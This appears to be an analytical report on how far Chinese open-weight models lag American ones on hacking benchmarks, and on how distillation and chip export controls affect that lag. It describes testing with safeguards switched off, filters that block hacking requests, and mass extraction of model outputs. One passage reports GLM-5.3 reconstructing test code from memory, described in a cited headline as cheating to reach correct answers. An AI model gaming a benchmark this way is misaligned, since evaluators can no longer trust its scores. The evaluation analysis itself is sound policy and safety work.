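The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which block many hacking requests in the public versions. The results are therefore a good comparison of what each country's labs can build, but not of what an ordinary user can get, since K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

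### How many months behind

K3's low score on ExploitBench may reflect a lag of only a few months. In CAISI's earlier assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. K3 scored 32%, so it was at least 100 days behind, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. But K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI considers about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. If that equivalence holds on ExploitBench, K3 was roughly three to five months behind. The gap in points is so large because the frontier jumped in April.

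AISI, the British institute, had published its own estimate before it could test K3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

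DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network than that range implies. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier in hacking even when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was more than seven months. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them, and it says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

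Other researchers have measured hacking ability by task length. Clark's *Import AI 452* summarises a study that used seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates from ten professionals. The study found that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind.

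| Source | Model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | GLM-5 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall hacking rating | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |

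The hacking lags are not clearly longer than the general ones. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall, so hacking was one of its stronger areas. Epoch's figures show a longer lag on hacking, at six to seven months, than on its general index, at four. But Epoch's stricter rule for deciding when a model has caught up gives a general lag of six months.

The table also can't show whether the lag is shrinking, because its estimates come from different tests. AISI warns that its own result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

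### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

By one measure, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview within about four months. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran several models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from a private exploit-building test. In the passage Willison quotes, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

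These percentages are too small to rank the two leaders. With one trial per task, the standard error of the difference would be about three points, so GLM-5.3 could be as good as Mythos Preview or far worse. The zeros are not conclusive either, because a model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 100 tasks 13% of the time. Anthropic also had a reason to stress how dangerous GLM-5.3 was, because it competes with Z.ai and was warning that the model lacked meaningful safeguards.

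Other evidence, however, supports a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was 54.4%, against 78.0% for an American rival, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3's score is close to the 57% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the two scores come from different testers. Epoch also reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each, so it can exploit real software as well as artificial targets.

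The security company Irregular tested both K3 and GLM-5.3 on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a scenario, but it solved nothing on Irregular's hardest suite, which requires original research on real targets. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 later completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once each. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

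Irregular traces the closed models' progress on these scenarios back to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. K3's first success therefore came about seven months after the release of the first American model to succeed. This lag is for a first success only, the lowest level of performance, and Irregular thinks the strongest closed models are still clearly more reliable.

#### Finding flaws and exploiting them

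Even before GLM-5.3, some headlines put Chinese models level with Mythos. Shortly after June, SecureWorld's *Alert* said that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been given, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57% in the same CAISI assessment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that an attacker needs to both find flaws and exploit them, and describes Mythos Preview as a major advance in exploit development.

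GLM-5.3 shows the same split. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, with a score of 84.5%, but trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, GLM-5.3 scored 23.8% at finding one common kind of flaw and Opus 4.8 scored 23.6%. The older GLM-5.2 scored 26.8% on the same test, and Semgrep cautions that results vary from run to run.

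Tests of how well models find flaws are also more prone to leakage, because many use open-source code that models have seen in training. Irregular planted flaws in such code and found that in about 80% of the successful runs by GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, it had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could help it spot the changes. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the finding is more a reason to distrust the test than to mark down GLM-5.3.

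### Chips, training choices or missing examples

A shortage of compute could explain why GLM-5.2 did worse on the long network than on short tasks, because long tasks take the most compute to train for. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with hacking knowledge than with staying reliable over a long operation. AISI is more cautious because when a model stalls partway through a network, the record doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

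GLM-5.3 is better evidence that training priorities matter. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, and Abdullahi reports that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. The improvement therefore came from post-training, about two months after GLM-5.2. Targeted practice seems to have raised GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score by about 30 points, while K3 scored only eight points higher than GLM-5.2 despite having almost four times as many parameters. Post-training also uses chips, so a defender of the controls can still argue that Z.ai would have done this sooner with more chips, but Z.ai evidently had enough to do it once it chose to.

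The Decoder offers a different explanation, based on the allegation that Moonshot distilled Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers to them would be scarce in any training data collected from Claude. K3 could have learned general knowledge and programming from Claude's outputs without learning to build exploits. According to The Decoder, the joint assessment supports this, since the institutes had to switch off safeguards to see what the American models could do.

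The assessment shows that such answers are hard for outsiders to obtain, but not that K3 learned its other skills from Claude. K3 was also far behind in research mathematics, where the same filters would not explain the gap. GLM-5.2's lag was shorter in hacking than overall, though one would expect it to be longer if Chinese labs depended on answers they couldn't get. GLM-5.3's progress suggests that a lab can make up for missing examples with practice tasks, because a program can check whether an exploit works without help from an American model.

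Training priorities explain more of the hacking gap than either alternative, at least for exploit building, which weakens the case that K3's poor result proves the chip controls work. This doesn't show how long a Chinese lab would take to match the next American advance, or whether more chips would shorten that time. In the months before GLM-5.3 arrived, Anthropic's selected partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, so even a four-month lag had practical value.

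## Chip shortages, distillation and delayed releases

A benchmark score does not show where a model's abilities came from. Moonshot may have reached K3's level partly by training on answers from American models, and partly by using American chips that the controls were supposed to keep from it. Both the answers and the chips became harder to get in late 2026. Within days of the November rule on overseas computing, people close to Chinese labs told reporters about delays.

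### How distillation transfers abilities

In its original form, distillation trains a "student" model to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities for the next token. After the words "The bridge is made of", the teacher might give steel 60%, stone 25% and wood 10%, so the student learns which alternatives are reasonable as well as which is likeliest. In the other form, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains, the student trains directly on text the teacher has written, and sees only the word "steel". For each token, training tries to reduce one of these two quantities:

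- Matching probabilities: −Σ P_teacher(*w*) log P_student(*w*), summed over every possible token *w*
- Training on text: −log P_student(*w*\*), where *w*\* is the token the teacher wrote

The first method needs the teacher's full probabilities, which anyone can get from an open-weight model but customers of a closed one generally can't. Chinese labs that distil Claude or GPT therefore have to rely mostly on text. Lambert prefers to call this training on synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

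Training on text alone from a stronger model can still save a lot of computing. Reinforcement learning depends on successful attempts, and a model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand attempts for each success. If worked examples from a stronger model raise its success rate to one in ten, it needs about ten. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes such data as an efficient way to get reasoning started.

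Distillation works best for skills that a written example can display, such as the steps of a proof or the usual fix for a software error. Long tasks are harder to teach this way because the student model soon makes mistakes that the teacher model would not have made, and it has no example of how to recover. Distillation also can't pass on answers that the teacher model doesn't give, such as the hacking answers that Anthropic's filters block. OpenAI has said that users linked to Moonshot tried to extract its models' reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

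But a student model can end up better than its teacher, as Interconnects points out, so K3's wins over Claude Fable 5 on some tests don't rule out distillation.

### How much Chinese labs rely on it

Distillation is common in China. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) presents the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers with little computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive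 query.

The review's examples are research projects and smaller models, so they don't show how much distillation contributed to a model like K3. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

American companies describe much larger operations. In February and June 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to the Chinese developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These figures come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) by SCSP, an American think tank, which cautions that nobody has independently verified them. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot.

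Even 23 million exchanges, at 2,000 tokens each, would come to only 46 billion tokens, less than half a percent of a ten-trillion-token training run. But post-training uses much less text, so 46 billion tokens could still matter a great deal there.

The counts don't closely match the labs' success. Alibaba's total in the first two disclosures was more than eight times Moonshot's, but in July Lambert ranked Moonshot third among the leading labs and Alibaba eighth. This is only weak evidence against distillation's importance, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects. Alibaba's exchanges also took place between late April and early June, which may have been too late to help the model Lambert ranked.

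A stronger claim came in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) named six Chinese developers and called distillation the "critical core" of their work. The agencies did not estimate how good the Chinese models would be without it. They also listed GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of V3, but they did not say so.

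The accusation that Claude Fable 5's outputs went into K3 is particularly hard to assess. Kratsios presented no evidence for it, and researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had time to use the outputs, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, which was probably too late to affect K3's main training run but early enough for some post-training.

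In the interview with Froman, McGuire added that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes like Fable. The name is weak evidence of distillation, because K3 could have picked it up from the large amount of Claude text on the web. A resemblance to Fable would be harder to explain that way, since Fable was so new.

Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. An American official familiar with those meetings told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, including engineering and data.

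K3's design supports Lambert's view that distillation contributed little to the model. Moonshot says two architectural changes, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, helped K3 get more capability out of the same compute. Moonshot could not have learned how to build either one from Claude's answers. Kimi Delta Attention is closely related to methods that academic researchers had published.

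DeepSeek's researchers seem to consider distillation more important than Lambert does. In October they estimated internally that losing it completely could increase their lag from 3–6 months to nine, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). An extra lag of three to six months would contradict the view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that a cut-off would not hamper Chinese labs massively. It would also mean that DeepSeek could build a fairly strong model without distillation. However, the estimate is second-hand and its basis is unknown.

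### Why copying makes scores converge

Suppose a Chinese lab would be *H* months behind working alone, but can copy a new American model in *D* months. Its measured lag will be roughly the smaller of the two. If copying takes four months, the benchmarks will show a four-month lag whether *H* is five or 15. The controls could therefore add ten months to *H* without changing the scores.

Copying can also start quickly. According to SCSP, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

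Distillation copies some skills better than others, so skills that are hard to copy should show a lag closer to *H*. K3's long lag in research mathematics might be an example. But a lab's choice of what to train for can also cause a long lag in one skill, and *H* depends on money and data as well as chips.

Both sides can therefore cite heavy distillation as support. Supporters of the follower reading can say that China would be much further behind without it, while supporters of the failure reading can answer that chip controls achieve little if a lab can get the results of American training for the price of a subscription.

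In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what is home-grown and what is derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation. They ask what the gap would look like if American companies deliberately slowed their progress. A Chinese lab that mostly copies would soon run out of new abilities to copy, while one that mostly does its own research could keep advancing and perhaps take the lead.

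### The chips behind K3 and LongCat-2.0

Four days after K3's launch, Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) reported that Moonshot had paused new subscriptions. The pause revealed a capacity shortage that K3's scores could not have shown. Interconnects noted that developers could still pay to use K3 in their own software. But any company can run short of capacity after a sudden success, so the pause doesn't prove that the controls caused the shortage.

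K3's development probably also depended on American chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive. The White House's accusation went beyond the use of chips in Thailand. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers", but he published no evidence for this, according to The Next Web. Renting chips abroad may have been legal at the time, but buying GB300s was not.

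If Moonshot did use such chips, K3 shows how well the company can do with American hardware, but it is little evidence of what Moonshot could build under rules that kept that hardware away. K3 is better evidence about the controls as the United States applied them before November 2026, which did not prevent Moonshot from building a near-frontier model.

Critics can fairly reply that some evasion is predictable and that a policy should be judged with that evasion included. By that standard, K3 counts seriously against the controls.

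LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, is a closer test of what Chinese labs can do without American chips. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese processors. Gordon (2026) writes in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that the model matched OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February. That put it about five months behind in late July, close to K3's lag on Epoch's index. If Chinese chips are enough to get that close, even perfect enforcement of the export controls might not hold the best Chinese labs back much further.

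That conclusion rests on Meituan's own account of the training, and Gordon doesn't name the tests on which LongCat-2.0 matched the American models. Meituan may also have used other chips for experiments before the final run. Distillation could have helped too, since the Reuters review includes a February 2026 paper in which Meituan and university researchers used GPT-4o's output to train a smaller model.

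### The November 2026 restrictions

BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from using chips remotely to get around the limits on chip shipments. According to Cornelißen, a data centre can provide Chinese companies with computing power equal to about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s, before its chip suppliers need a licence.

A lab could run useful experiments on 750 H100s but could not train a leading model on them in a reasonable time. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would take about 19 months to do the computing that Luong estimates went into Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

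Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also covers "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as though they were one. Dividing a training run among connected sites would not avoid it. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving their Chinese customers.

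OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile made their models harder to distil. The September advisory recommends ways to do this, including watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work. Constantin says Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Labs can also learn from open-weight models, and Lambert thinks these are reducing the need for Claude or GPT as teachers (*How distillation is used today*). According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, even a permanent cut-off would probably be only a temporary setback, though a worse one for independent labs than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

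The first delayed model is GLM-5.5, Z.ai's next flagship, which has roughly three trillion parameters. Z.ai had planned to release it in November but missed that date, two people told Reuters. One of them said safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The same person said Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, The Business Times reported. On 23 November, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like a model with two to three trillion parameters.

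Moonshot expects the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing. That would delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The News International. It is trying to rent more computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting in Europe would not easily solve the problem, because the licence requirement applies to data centres worldwide.

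Longer intervals between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were no further behind when it came out. Suppose Moonshot is three months behind at each release. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows to nine months before the next release and averages six months. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine. Intermediate updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce that increase, if Moonshot still had enough chips to train them.

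### Whether the restrictions caused the delays

These reports are more useful for judging the controls than another benchmark score, because a lab's money, staff and data change little in the few weeks after it loses access to chips.

The only delay so far, though, is weak evidence about the effect of chip restrictions. GLM-5.5 missed its November date less than two weeks after the rule took effect, and existing data centres still had until February to get licences, so the rule can explain little of the delay. Distillation safeguards might explain it, as one of Reuters' sources said, but so might the difficulty of training a model four times as large as GLM-5.4. The slowdown at Moonshot and the further delay at Z.ai are predictions of the rule's effects.

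Rental prices may give some independent evidence of an effect. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. This is consistent with a loss of Chinese customers, but chip prices also fall for other reasons, and a 7% change is small.

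Constantin, The Business Times and The News International also all draw on the same Reuters report, so they amount to one account of the delays. The report's sources are anonymous and may have reasons to blame Washington. A late model is less embarrassing if American rules caused the delay, and complaints might influence BIS, which Morrison Foerster notes is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January. But Moonshot's insiders also have a reason not to exaggerate its problems, because the company was trying to raise money in July at a valuation of up to $50 billion.

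If the delays grow in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much each restriction contributed, because the two came so close together. Comparing companies should help. Moonshot is exposed to both, since it rents chips abroad and reportedly distils American models. Z.ai has switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips, which should protect it somewhat from the rule.

Alibaba would be an especially useful comparison. Interconnected expects large companies like it to cope best without distillation, but The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that another company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Malaysia. If Alibaba's releases are delayed as much as Moonshot's, a chip shortage is the likelier cause. If the independent labs fall behind while Alibaba keeps its pace, the safeguards against distillation probably matter more, though Alibaba's greater wealth could also explain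 the difference.
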